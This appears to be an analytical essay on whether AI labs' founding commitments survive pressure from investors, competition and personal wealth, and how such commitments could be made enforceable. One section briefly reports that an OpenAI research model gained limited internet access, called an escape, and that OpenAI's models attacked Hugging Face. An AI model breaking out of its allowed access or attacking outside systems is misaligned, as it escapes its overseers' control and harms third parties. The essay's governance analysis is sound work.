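Kolter's testimony is the best evidence that OpenAI's nonprofit has slowed down the business, but OpenAI has not disclosed which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. The cost could be anywhere from almost nothing, for a two-day delay to a minor update, to a great deal of money, for a delay of several months to a leading model. Kolter said that nobody pushed back, which could be because managers respect the committee or because it has never asked for anything expensive.

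OpenAI would presumably have released at least the two models sooner if the committee had not intervened. Whether a founding commitment explains the delays depends partly on when they happened. Before October 2025, the committee's authority came only from OpenAI's own governance and its promise of nonprofit control. Since then, California and Delaware have also required OpenAI to preserve that authority, so their requirement could explain a later delay just as well.

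### Anthropic's decision to hold back the first Claude

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but did not release it that year. In its March 2023 essay on AI safety, the company wrote that it had decided to use the model for safety research first. It released Claude only after the gap between the model and the best publicly available AI had narrowed. This fits Gwern's recollection of a rule against releasing first.

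The claimed sacrifice is that Anthropic missed the chance to launch the first hugely popular AI chatbot. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, about four months before Claude came out, and has had far more users ever since. Anthropic could have tried to launch first, but few people predicted ChatGPT's success, and OpenAI presented it as a research preview. Anthropic may therefore have thought it was giving up much less than it did, which makes the decision weaker evidence of willingness to sacrifice than its refusal in 2026.

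Anthropic may also have waited to release its 2022 model for practical reasons. It was a young company with much less money than it has now, and it may not have had the staff or computing power to serve millions of people. Outsiders can't check how good the model was or how close it was to being a usable product. The account comes mainly from Anthropic, which benefits from being seen as the lab that waited.

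OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT shows what a lab without such a rule might have done, so the case probably meets the second part of the test. The third part is uncertain because Anthropic had published no commitment to hold back. If a commitment explains the delay, it was the private understanding some early supporters remember.

### OpenAI's training pauses in 2026

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The pause was expensive because frontier training uses huge amounts of computing power, and it also gave rivals a chance to gain ground. But OpenAI didn't need a founding promise to see the danger. Another escape could have led to lawsuits and penalties as well as harm to other people.

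The Charter contains general language about safety but no rule that required a pause in these circumstances. OpenAI's later policy on dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, is more likely to have prompted an earlier slowdown. On August 18, OpenAI announced that it would slow its training while it adopted new safeguards. Its models had attacked Hugging Face the month before, and a preliminary assessment had found that its next model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. The framework calls for stopping further development when a model reaches that level.

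However, OpenAI had not yet written the safeguards the framework was supposed to contain for such a model, and *Not For Private Gain* concluded that the company was improvising them. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on August 28. The framework may have influenced the August slowdown, but the attack on Hugging Face explains it at least as well. Neither pause is evidence that founding promises work, though both were sensible, and stopping after a serious incident may do more for safety than keeping many of those promises.

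### What the successful cases share

| Case | Real cost? | Different choice without the commitment? | Does the commitment explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's refusal, 2026 | Yes, and Anthropic knew the risk | Very probably | Yes, through a later usage policy |
| Altman's dismissal, 2023 | Yes, for five days | Probably | Partly |
| OpenAI committee's delays | Unknown | Probably | Partly, depending on the dates |
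| First Claude, 2022 | Probably, but perhaps unforeseen | Probably | Possibly, through a private understanding |
| OpenAI's pause, September 2026 | Yes | No | No, an incident does |

Anthropic's refusal is the only strong success, while the committee's delays and the first Claude are weaker ones. In each case, people kept the commitment by declining to sign a contract, approve a release or launch a product. A few people can do this without anyone else's help. OpenAI's directors needed much more cooperation in 2023 because they still had to run the company after dismissing Altman.

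In each of these successes, somebody first had to turn a broad founding purpose into a narrower rule or procedure that applied to a particular decision. Anthropic's negotiators, for example, relied on a ban on two named uses to decide which contract terms to reject, which they could not have done with a purpose as broad as "benefit humanity."

In every successful case, the people running the lab also accepted the limit. Amodei defended Anthropic's restrictions himself, and Kolter met no resistance at OpenAI. In the only one of these cases where directors used a founding commitment against a chief executive who fought back, the 2023 dismissal, the chief executive won.

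## Why do founding commitments weaken?

Anthropic's refusal to lift its two military restrictions was unusual, because labs reinterpreted or dropped most of the founding commitments that came under serious pressure. They usually had several reasons at once. A lab may need money from people who dislike a promise, face rivals who never made it, and employ staff who would be richer without it.

### Capital

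OpenAI's founders did not at first expect computing power to matter most. In February 2016 Ilya Sutskever told Musk that big computer clusters were worth having but "play a less important role" than new ideas. By June 2017 he had changed his mind, according to emails OpenAI later published. Researchers could now run a single experiment 100 times larger in about the same time, and he wrote that "95% of progress comes from the ability to run big experiments quickly."

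In July 2017 Sutskever estimated that AGI would need less than $10 billion of hardware. Nine days later, Greg Brockman proposed that OpenAI remain a nonprofit until the end of that year and become a for-profit in 2018. Both statements come from emails that OpenAI chose to publish, but Sutskever gave a similar account under oath, telling jurors that "to make progress in AI, you need a big computer" (O'Brien, 2026, *Could anything but profit steer AI?*).

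Donations to OpenAI fell far short of $10 billion. OpenAI says Altman and Brockman originally planned to raise $100 million, and *Not for Private Gain* says the nonprofit eventually received $130.5 million. Labs have since raised and committed far more. Mowshowitz found that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reported its purchase and lease commitments.

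| Sum | Amount |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's original fundraising plan, 2015 | $100 million |
| Donations to OpenAI's nonprofit | $130.5 million |
| Sutskever's upper estimate for AGI hardware, 2017 | $10 billion |
| Money raised by Anthropic by October 2026 | $141 billion |
| Anthropic's purchase and lease obligations, November 2026 | $900.9 billion |

Sutskever was estimating the cost of building AGI, while Anthropic's obligations also cover computers used to serve customers. Even so, no donor could pay for a lab on this scale.

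Investors negotiate for rights in return for money, and lawyers write those rights into a contract or the lab's certificate of incorporation. The original promise may stay on the lab's website, but it has less legal force than the investor's right. Microsoft's reported veto over a merger under OpenAI's assist clause is an example. In December 2024, OpenAI's board wrote that investors "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness" (Fortune, 2024), and ten months later OpenAI abolished its profit caps. Anthropic's trust has had "failsafe" provisions for stockholders from the start, according to the Future of Life Institute (2026).

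A lab that needs capital can still refuse some of an investor's terms. In December 2018, three months before OpenAI announced its for-profit arm, Altman told Musk that it had enough money for about two years "even with aggressive growth". So OpenAI had some time to bargain. Anthropic later raised far more while giving Amazon and Google shares without general voting rights. Labs needed investors because computing was expensive, but how much they conceded also depended on how eager those investors were.

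### Competition

Competition was one of the reasons for founding OpenAI. In May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that AI development probably couldn't be stopped, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

An invented example shows how a race can keep labs from acting on good intentions. Two labs each decide whether to hold back or race. Each number rates how good a result is for a lab, counting its profits and its safety.

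| | Lab B holds back | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A holds back** | A gets 8, B gets 8 | A gets 2, B gets 10 |
| **Lab A races** | A gets 10, B gets 2 | A gets 5, B gets 5 |

A does better by racing whatever B does. It gets 10 instead of 8 if B holds back, and 5 instead of 2 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and get 5 each, although each would have got 8 if both had held back.

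Now suppose both labs have promised to hold back, and breaking the promise carries a penalty of 4. Racing is then worth 6 against a lab that holds back and 1 against a lab that races. Holding back is better in both cases, so both labs hold back and each gets 8. Any penalty above 3 has this effect. With a penalty between 2 and 3, each lab would hold back only if it trusted the other to do the same.

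If only A faces the penalty, A holds back, B races, and A gets a payoff of 2. A founding commitment usually puts a lab in A's position, because its rivals have not promised anything. But if the penalty for breaking the promise is less than 3, A does better to race and accept it.

Labs often cite competition when they change course. Anthropic did so when it openly dropped its pause commitment, and Google did the same with its list of excluded AI applications. But labs also helped create this competition. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start a rival, and the Reuters article *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (The Star, 2026) suggests that the generative AI boom might have come later without the rivalry between the two companies.

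The example also makes restraint look harder than it is, because each lab chooses only once. Real labs choose repeatedly and can respond to what their rivals do. The example would not have predicted Anthropic's decision to delay training in November 2026 without waiting for anyone else.

Labs could try to reach the better result by agreeing on penalties for all of them, but this carries legal risks. A lawsuit reported in September 2026 accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, according to Noovo Info's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI et Google sont accusées d'avoir conclu un accord illégal* (2026). Journal du Net's *OpenAI, Anthropic et Google DeepMind travaillent à la création d'un organe* (2026) reports that the self-regulatory body several labs were planning might need a new law to avoid similar legal trouble. The lawyer Evan Miller argues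 in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that labs already have more room to work together on safety than the antitrust debate suggests. If so, antitrust law only partly excuses their failure to agree.

### Time inconsistency

In 1977 the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described a problem known as time inconsistency. A plan that is best today can stop being the best choice by the time it has to be carried out, even if the planner's goals have not changed.

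In one of their examples, a government tries to discourage building on a flood plain by announcing that it will not pay for flood defenses. But once people have built houses there, protecting them is better than letting them flood, so the government pays. People who foresee this will ignore the announcement and build.

A lab's promise can have the same structure. Suppose a promise brings a new lab recruits and donations worth 5 units, and there is a 10% chance that the lab will one day have to keep it and lose 20 units by doing so. The expected loss is 2, so the founders have good reason to make the promise and can do so sincerely. If that day comes, the lab already has the recruits and donations, and faces only the loss of 20. It will keep the promise only if breaking it would be even worse, perhaps because of lawsuits, lost staff or the founders' own consciences.

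In September 2017, Brockman and Sutskever were negotiating with Musk over a company that would have given him the power to control AGI. Musk had told them that he did not want this control, but they wrote to him that he might keep absolute control as AGI came closer "despite current intent to the contrary". They wanted a structure that would not depend on his intentions.

In March 2019 OpenAI asked the public to rely on its intentions, saying it was committed to its mission "regardless of how the world evolves". It also created legal safeguards, including caps on investors' profits. Investors gave up little by accepting the caps when few expected OpenAI to make enormous profits. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, testified that most people at his company had been "very skeptical" of the claims about AI at the time. The caps became much more costly for investors once OpenAI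 looked likely to succeed.

Time inconsistency is hard to prove in any one case. A founder who never meant a promise would also abandon it when it became expensive to keep, and so might one who had come to think it was a mistake. The theory also doesn't explain why so many recruits and donors believed the labs, since Kydland and Prescott assumed that people would expect the reversal.

### Vague triggers and self-judgment

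OpenAI's assist clause, its promise to help a rival under certain conditions, has not been tested. The conditions are vague, and OpenAI decides whether a rival meets them. Its leaders could therefore decline to help without breaking the promise, and wanting no rival to qualify might lead them to sincerely believe that none does.

Labs still make promises and judge for themselves whether they have kept them. On September 29, 2026, the heads of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, criticizes the commitment for leaving audits to the companies' own boards and giving no public authority the power to impose sanctions.

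Vague wording was sometimes hard to avoid. Nobody in 2018 could have written a precise test for being close to AGI, and a bad test might have forced OpenAI to stop for no good reason. Specific promises don't always last either. Anthropic openly dropped its pause commitment, which was much more specific than OpenAI's mission. OpenAI kept its promise to benefit humanity in name but reinterpreted it. Specific wording may mainly make it harder for a lab to abandon a promise without admitting it.

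### Departures and personal wealth

Some of the people who cared most about a promise later left the lab. Dario Amodei, who reportedly pressed for the assist clause, left OpenAI, and so did Ilya Sutskever, who co-wrote its launch announcement. Their successors did not take part in the arguments behind these commitments and have less reputation invested in them.

Departures can't be the main explanation, though, because founders who stayed also revised their promises. Altman and Brockman led OpenAI through its restructuring, and Demis Hassabis defended Google's military work. All seven of Anthropic's co-founders stayed, but Anthropic still dropped its commitment to pause. Some people may have left because a promise was already weakening.

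Money gives people who stay at a lab a personal reason to welcome a change in its commitments. Brockman testified that his stake in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). Musk's lawyer then questioned him about a line from his 2017 journal: "Financially, what will take me to $1B?"

That line shows only that Brockman thought about getting rich. The September 2017 email to Musk and Altman is better evidence that money affected a decision about governance. Brockman and Sutskever admitted in it that they had "allowed the idea of financial return" to drive their decisions, and that this was why they had not objected sooner to Musk's demand for control. The admission was embarrassing, and they made it long before any lawsuit. But they also corrected the mistake, so the prospect of wealth did not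 determine the outcome.

OpenAI also had a practical reason to offer staff a share in its success. In January 2018 Brockman told Musk that it was losing people "pretty much only on comp" (pay). A lab that refused on principle to make its staff rich might have lost the researchers it needed.

Anthropic's founders have tried to limit the conflict by pledging to give away 80% of their shares. Lichtenberg reports that each founder owns about 240 million shares, which would have been worth roughly $20 billion when trading began. At that price, each would still have about $4 billion after fulfilling the pledge.

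Giving shares away doesn't remove the financial pressure, because the recipients then depend on the share price. Anthropic has put about 5% of its stock into its own Public Benefit Fund, and nearly all of the OpenAI Foundation's wealth is tied to OpenAI's value. A director who cared only about charity could still oppose an expensive pause in development because it would leave less money to give away.

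### Were the early promises mistaken?

Labs often explain a change by saying they have learned something. Altman said in 2022 that OpenAI "did not expect massive scale to be as important as it turned out", and the emails from 2016 and 2017 support his account. Sutskever changed his mind about computing power in private, before OpenAI had a for-profit arm or any outside investors.

The need for capital explains the creation of the for-profit arm much better than the later removal of the profit caps. OpenAI already expected to need billions of dollars when it designed the caps. In December 2024 its board wrote that it "once again" needed more capital than it had imagined. The board may have been right, but a lab can give the same reason whenever it wants to relax a limit.

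Four signs help to distinguish an honest revision from a convenient one:

- **Advance notice.** The lab announces the change early enough for people to object or leave.
- **Reasons.** It explains what it used to believe, what it believes now and what evidence changed its mind.
- **A cost.** It gives something up. A revision that only benefits the lab is what we would expect under either explanation.
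- **An equivalent replacement.** If the old promise protected against a danger that still exists, the new one offers similar protection.

A lab that only wanted to escape a promise could still give notice and plausible reasons, but it would find it harder to fake a sacrifice or an equivalent replacement for the promise.

| Change | Notice | Reasons | Cost to the lab | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
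| OpenAI's profit caps (dropped openly) | About ten months' notice of "conventional equity" | Investors wanted ordinary shares | None apparent | Partial, as the nonprofit received a fixed stake |
| Anthropic's pause (dropped openly) | A general warning that the policy would change | Pausing alone would not work | More reporting | Weaker, as disclosure does not stop training |
| DeepMind's ban on military use (dropped quietly) | None | Given only after journalists asked | None apparent | None that lasted |

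Anthropic has a better case for honest revision than Google, but none of the three labs offered an equivalent replacement.

Most of the lasting changes to founding commitments loosened them. If labs were only correcting mistakes, they should sometimes have found that a commitment was too weak and made it stricter. They have adopted some stricter rules, such as Anthropic's waiting period for new frontier models in November 2026, but Amodei described his company's voluntary steps as experiments. Learning probably explains some of the changes, but labs mostly acted on the lessons that suited them.

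### Did legal form change the outcome?

If financial pressure weakens a lab's promises, its legal structure might protect them. On November 19, 2026, the AI Now Institute, which researches AI and the public interest, published Lévesque's comparison of three companies with different legal structures: Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

Lévesque argues that all three converged on for-profit goals because AI requires so much capital. In an earlier summary, *Coming Soon* (2026), Lévesque also predicts that selling shares to the public will further weaken the incentive to put mission above profit, although it will give activist shareholders new ways to object.

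Founding commitments weakened in similar ways under three different legal structures, which is good evidence that an unusual legal form is not enough to protect them. The Pentagon dispute supports this. Google, a conventional corporation, and OpenAI, which was controlled by a nonprofit, both accepted "lawful use" terms. Anthropic refused, but there is no public evidence that its trust influenced the decision.

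Legal form affected who could object. Because OpenAI's nonprofit was a charity, two attorneys general could press OpenAI to preserve nonprofit control, which it kept under outside pressure. DeepMind was a subsidiary with a private agreement, so no public official had similar power to protect its ethics board, which was quietly dropped.

Limiting investors' profits can also weaken their support for safety. A profit-seeking investor may support expensive safety work because it prevents lawsuits or scandals and makes the company more valuable in the long run. In *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, a study of the designs that OpenAI and Anthropic adopted to restrain the profit motive, Weiss (2026) argues that capping returns weakens this motive because the investor gains less from that extra value. OpenAI's caps may therefore have protected the nonprofit's share of the profits while giving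 investors less reason to support caution.

Three companies are too few to separate the effect of legal form from everything else that differed between them. Founders who worried most about AI were also more likely to choose an unusual structure, so a company's good conduct might come from its founders rather than its structure. The cases are also not independent, because Anthropic's founders had worked within OpenAI's structure. Anthropic's trust has only very recently become a source of control. A better test would need a well-funded leading lab with no shareholders, but none exists.

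## How could a founding commitment be made credible?

A commitment is credible if outsiders can rely on it without trusting whoever runs the lab. An unusual legal form did not protect founding commitments, but labs could write the commitments themselves to be harder to escape. Researchers have scored AI companies on promises they made to governments, and the results give some idea of which promises need the most protection.

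### Which voluntary commitments have companies kept?

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* turned eight commitments from 2023 into 30 yes-or-no questions and gave 16 companies an average score of 53%. Two people scored every answer separately, agreed on about 76% of them, and settled the rest with their colleagues.

OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77% and Microsoft at 73%. Apple came last with 13%. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69%, while the eight that signed two months later averaged 45%. The researchers suspect that the early signers' normal business practices already matched the commitments better. If so, a high score may be weak evidence that a promise changed anything.

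| Promise | Result | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Report what a model can do | All 16 companies | It helps to sell the model |
| Mark AI-generated sound and images | 92% on average | Half the companies made no such models, but the other half still averaged 84% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% on average | Companies' policies on outside research were unclear |
| Protect model weights | 17% on average | Security is expensive, and companies disclose little about it |
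| Share non-public information with government | 2 of 16 companies | Only OpenAI and Anthropic had formal testing agreements |

Companies did best when they already had a commercial reason to keep the promise or an industry standard to follow. The White House had not set up any way to monitor compliance, so the researchers recommend that, six months after making a commitment, companies publish a report on what they have done.

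AI companies made a second set of promises at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, 16 companies agreed not to develop or deploy AI systems if they could not sufficiently reduce the risks. They had until February 2025 to publish their safety policies. The Midas Project (2025) found in its Seoul Commitment Tracker that most of them, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, had not met every part of the promise. Four more companies signed later, but only twelve of the twenty have published a policy, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by the evaluation group METR.

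*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rated how much those twelve policies promise, using 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so labs could promise much more than they do. The White House study measured whether companies kept their promises, and a lab can do well on that measure by promising little.

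### What a credible commitment needs

A commitment should take effect when something happens that outsiders can observe. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, because they relied on words such as "severe" and "acceptable". A number is clearer, but labs may be tempted to manage the measurement instead of the danger, and they can also remove the number. Google DeepMind's definition of a dangerous acceleration of research once included the example of doubling the 2020–2024 rate. The company later replaced this with acceleration from "historical rates", while announcing that it had "sharpened" its definitions. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) found this change by comparing the two versions.

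Someone other than the lab should decide whether the event has happened. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that labs currently define safety, assess themselves and interpret the results. An outside judge needs access to unreleased models and enough expertise to understand them, and should not depend on the lab for income. Outsiders also need to know what standard the judge applies. Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that in August 2026 the White House decided to show its framework for vetting new models only to selected companies.

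A founding commitment is credible only if the lab would lose more by breaking it than by keeping it. California's AI safety law, SB 53, sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a large developer's own framework. Anthropic had revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Lévesque, so it took in $1 million about every 12 minutes. Even this small penalty may have had a side effect, because a company that can be fined for breaking its own promises has a reason to promise less. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate framework to comply with SB 53 and European rules. Not For Private Gain calls it a "watered-down version" of OpenAI's existing Preparedness Framework. The older document commits OpenAI to working with third parties on safety tests, while the new one says only that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input".

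Changes to the promise should be slow and public. Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions of companies' safety frameworks. Where a company published an account of its changes, the account did not show exactly what had happened to 64% of the commitments that changed materially, and for 30% it did not mention even the general type of commitment. Three quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them elsewhere, and companies were less likely to disclose a weakening than a strengthening. Zhu used AI models for much of the coding and had no second human coder, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but other AI models found a similar pattern in a sample.

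A marked-up copy showing every edit would solve much of this problem. Anthropic published one for five of the seven revisions to its Responsible Scaling Policy that Zhu examined, but not for version 3.0, which removed the pause commitment. Anthropic explained the removal at length, but Zhu counted 27 other material changes that the explanation didn't mention. Slowing down amendments is also risky, because a lab may need to correct a mistake quickly. A lab could be allowed to tighten a rule immediately but required to wait before loosening one, although some changes do both.

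Finally, somebody outside the lab needs the right to sue to enforce the commitment. If everyone has that right, competitors can use it to harass the lab, but if only one person has it, the lab can try to win that person over. Two or three enforcers with different interests, such as a state official and a charity, would be harder to win over.

### Comparing the instruments

| Instrument | Strength | Cost | How it can be undone |
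|---|---|---|---|
| Charter provision needing a supermajority | Directors cannot remove it alone | Mistakes are hard to correct | Enough shareholders agree, or a merger replaces the certificate |
| Special voting shares | The holder can replace directors without going to court | A few people gain great power | The holder gives up the shares or becomes loyal to management |
| Contract with an outside beneficiary | The beneficiary can sue | The lab must settle exact terms in advance | Both sides agree to change it, perhaps for a payment |
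| Attorney general's condition | A public official can enforce it | Available mainly when a lab needs that official's cooperation | The official agrees to a change or neglects enforcement |
| Securities-law disclosure | Investors can sue over false statements | Companies write cautiously and reveal less about their aims | The company discloses a new plan |
| Embedded outside evaluators | They can see problems that the public cannot | The lab has to share secrets | The lab ends their access, if it was voluntary |
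| Legislation | It binds rivals too | It is slow to pass, and a bad rule affects every lab | Lawmakers repeal it, or officials do not enforce it |

A supermajority requirement offers less protection than it seems to. Delaware lets a company require, say, 80% of votes to change a particular provision. Under that rule, Anthropic's founders, who control 50.1% of general votes, would also need about 60% of the Class A votes. But most shareholders profit when a lab relaxes an expensive promise, so they might gladly agree. Requiring the consent of a person or body with no shares would be a better safeguard.

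Special shares can give an outside body that power, as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust shows, but the trustees still need someone to tell them when a model is dangerous. Embedded evaluators could do this. Amodei says Anthropic had begun to work with some by November 2026, and he wants a law requiring all frontier companies to admit them. Evaluators would add little if they could report only to management, so they should also be able to report directly to the trustees or a regulator.

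A promise binds one lab while its rivals race ahead, and only legislation deals with that problem. Amodei wants governments to be able to block dangerous training or releases through a defined process that avoids "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Lifland supports this power but doubts that officials can avoid contested judgments, because the science of assessing AI risk is too immature. Governments can also change their minds. President Trump issued an executive order revoking earlier orders that had set federal AI safety requirements, though an act of Congress would be harder to undo.

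### The antitrust obstacle

Labs could try to bind each other by contract, but they would risk antitrust lawsuits like *Buist v. Anthropic*. Four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California on September 18, 2026. They allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, in violation of section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. They argue that subscribers would get less for their money, and they want triple damages and an order to stop the alleged agreement.

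Section 1 of the Sherman Act requires an agreement, and companies are free to slow down independently. Plaintiffs normally cannot demand internal documents this early in a case, so the four plaintiffs here relied on press reports and executives' public statements. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the complaint treats Amodei's September essay as an offer and the other leaders' replies as acceptance. It describes the deal as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The confirmation came from OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, who said that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

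Amodei had written that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption to begin the work. In their complaint, the plaintiffs also cite Amodei's statement as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk, and Altman's reply as evidence of intent.

The evidence that the labs agreed to slow down seems weak. Altman praised Amodei's idea, but OpenAI matched only the promise to admit outside evaluators. Lehane's statement is better evidence that the labs were cooperating, although they could have worked together on safety without agreeing on speed. The court had not certified the lawsuit as a class action as of October 3, when Levine (2026) last updated *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*.

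A waiver's effect would depend on who issued it. A federal agency could promise not to prosecute labs for certain conversations, but private plaintiffs like those in *Buist* could still sue. Congress could protect the labs from private lawsuits too. Even then, an exemption would only allow the labs to make a deal. It would not require them to slow down, or penalize a lab for leaving the deal, unless Congress added those terms.

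Congress may not be willing to grant an exemption. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would support one, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. The Trump administration called the companies' request "moat-digging", an attempt to keep out competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, consider the request a ruse. Their suspicion is reasonable for a broad exemption, which could also protect agreements on prices or customers. It is less persuasive for a narrow one that covers only named safety measures and requires the labs to publish their agreements.

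The plaintiffs do not object to a lab slowing down on its own or to companies asking for regulation. A founding commitment that one lab writes into its own certificate therefore carries much less antitrust risk than a pact between rivals.

### Redrafting the assist clause

OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a safer project and assist it has no measurable trigger or outside judge. A stronger version could work like this, with numbers chosen only for illustration:

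1. **Trigger.** Twice a year, an independent body tests leading models on 500 secret tasks taken from paid work. The clause takes effect if a rival's model completes 80% of them to a professional standard and OpenAI's best model, released or not, scores at least 10 percentage points lower.
2. **Panel.** Five people named in OpenAI's certificate have 60 days to decide whether the rival meets a published safety standard. They may not own shares in any AI developer, and California's attorney general fills vacancies.
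3. **Deadline.** If the panel approves the rival, OpenAI has 30 days to stop training more capable models and offer the rival its safety research. OpenAI may continue to sell its existing products.
4. **Remedy.** If OpenAI misses the deadline, the attorney general or the rival can ask a court to halt its training. An independent charity also receives new shares equal to 5% of the company.
5. **Amendment.** OpenAI must give a year's public notice of any change and obtain the panel's consent. It cannot change the clause while the panel is considering a case.

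This version settles several questions that the original left open. It requires a measured lead, so a close race between four labs would not trigger it. It also makes clear that OpenAI could keep its customers.

OpenAI could still escape the clause. It might train its models on similar tasks until they were only 9 points behind, even if the rival was much further ahead at AI research. It could have a partner company train the next model and sell it under OpenAI's name. It could challenge the panel's decision in court and keep training until a judge ruled. If most of its researchers resigned and started a new company, the clause would not bind them.

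OpenAI might also decide to pay the penalty. Suppose the company would be worth $800 billion if it continued and $400 billion if it stopped. After giving up 5%, its existing shareholders would still have $760 billion, so breaking the promise would leave them $360 billion better off. The penalty would have to exceed half the company to make stopping the better choice for them. A court order to stop training is therefore a much more important remedy than the share penalty.

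The rival could also abuse the clause. To remove its main competitor, it might prepare its model specifically for the test and then refuse OpenAI's help. Better drafting could close some of these gaps. For example, the clause could cover partner companies and require OpenAI to stop training during an appeal. But each addition would make the clause more damaging if the trigger turned out to be wrong.

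### The case for flexible promises

The trigger could easily be wrong, because founders have to choose it before they know how the technology will develop. Someone drafting a measurable assist clause for OpenAI in April 2018 might have used GLUE, a set of language tests released that month. By mid-2019, models scored higher than non-expert humans on it. A binding clause based on GLUE could have forced OpenAI to abandon its main work when nobody was close to AGI.

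Other early promises might have done harm if OpenAI had been unable to change them. In 2016 it told the tax authority that it would regularly release its software under open-source licenses. If that promise had been permanently binding, OpenAI might later have had to publish models capable of serious cyberattacks. The founders could have written a safety exception, but someone would then have had to decide when it applied.

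Flexible promises can also be more ambitious. Companies can experiment with different methods when they are not mainly trying to reduce their legal risk. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that leaving decisions to a lab's discretion may be pragmatic while technical uncertainty is so great, although it limits what outsiders can check.

These are good reasons to let a lab change its rules, but not to let it judge alone whether a change is justified. Zhu found that most revisions weakened commitments. Being free to update a policy also doesn't guarantee that a lab will keep it current. By September 2026, OpenAI had gone 17 months without updating its Preparedness Framework.

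A lab could instead let its technical rules change but fix the procedure for changing them. For instance, it could replace an outdated test only after publishing a marked-up copy showing the change and persuading an outside panel that the new test gives at least as much protection.

A lab could also make a promise with an expiry date, binding itself for two years and then either renewing the promise publicly or letting it lapse. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period for new frontier models would suit this approach because it is easy to define. Anthropic could still abandon the wait when the term ended, but staff, funders and regulators would know in advance how long they could rely on it.
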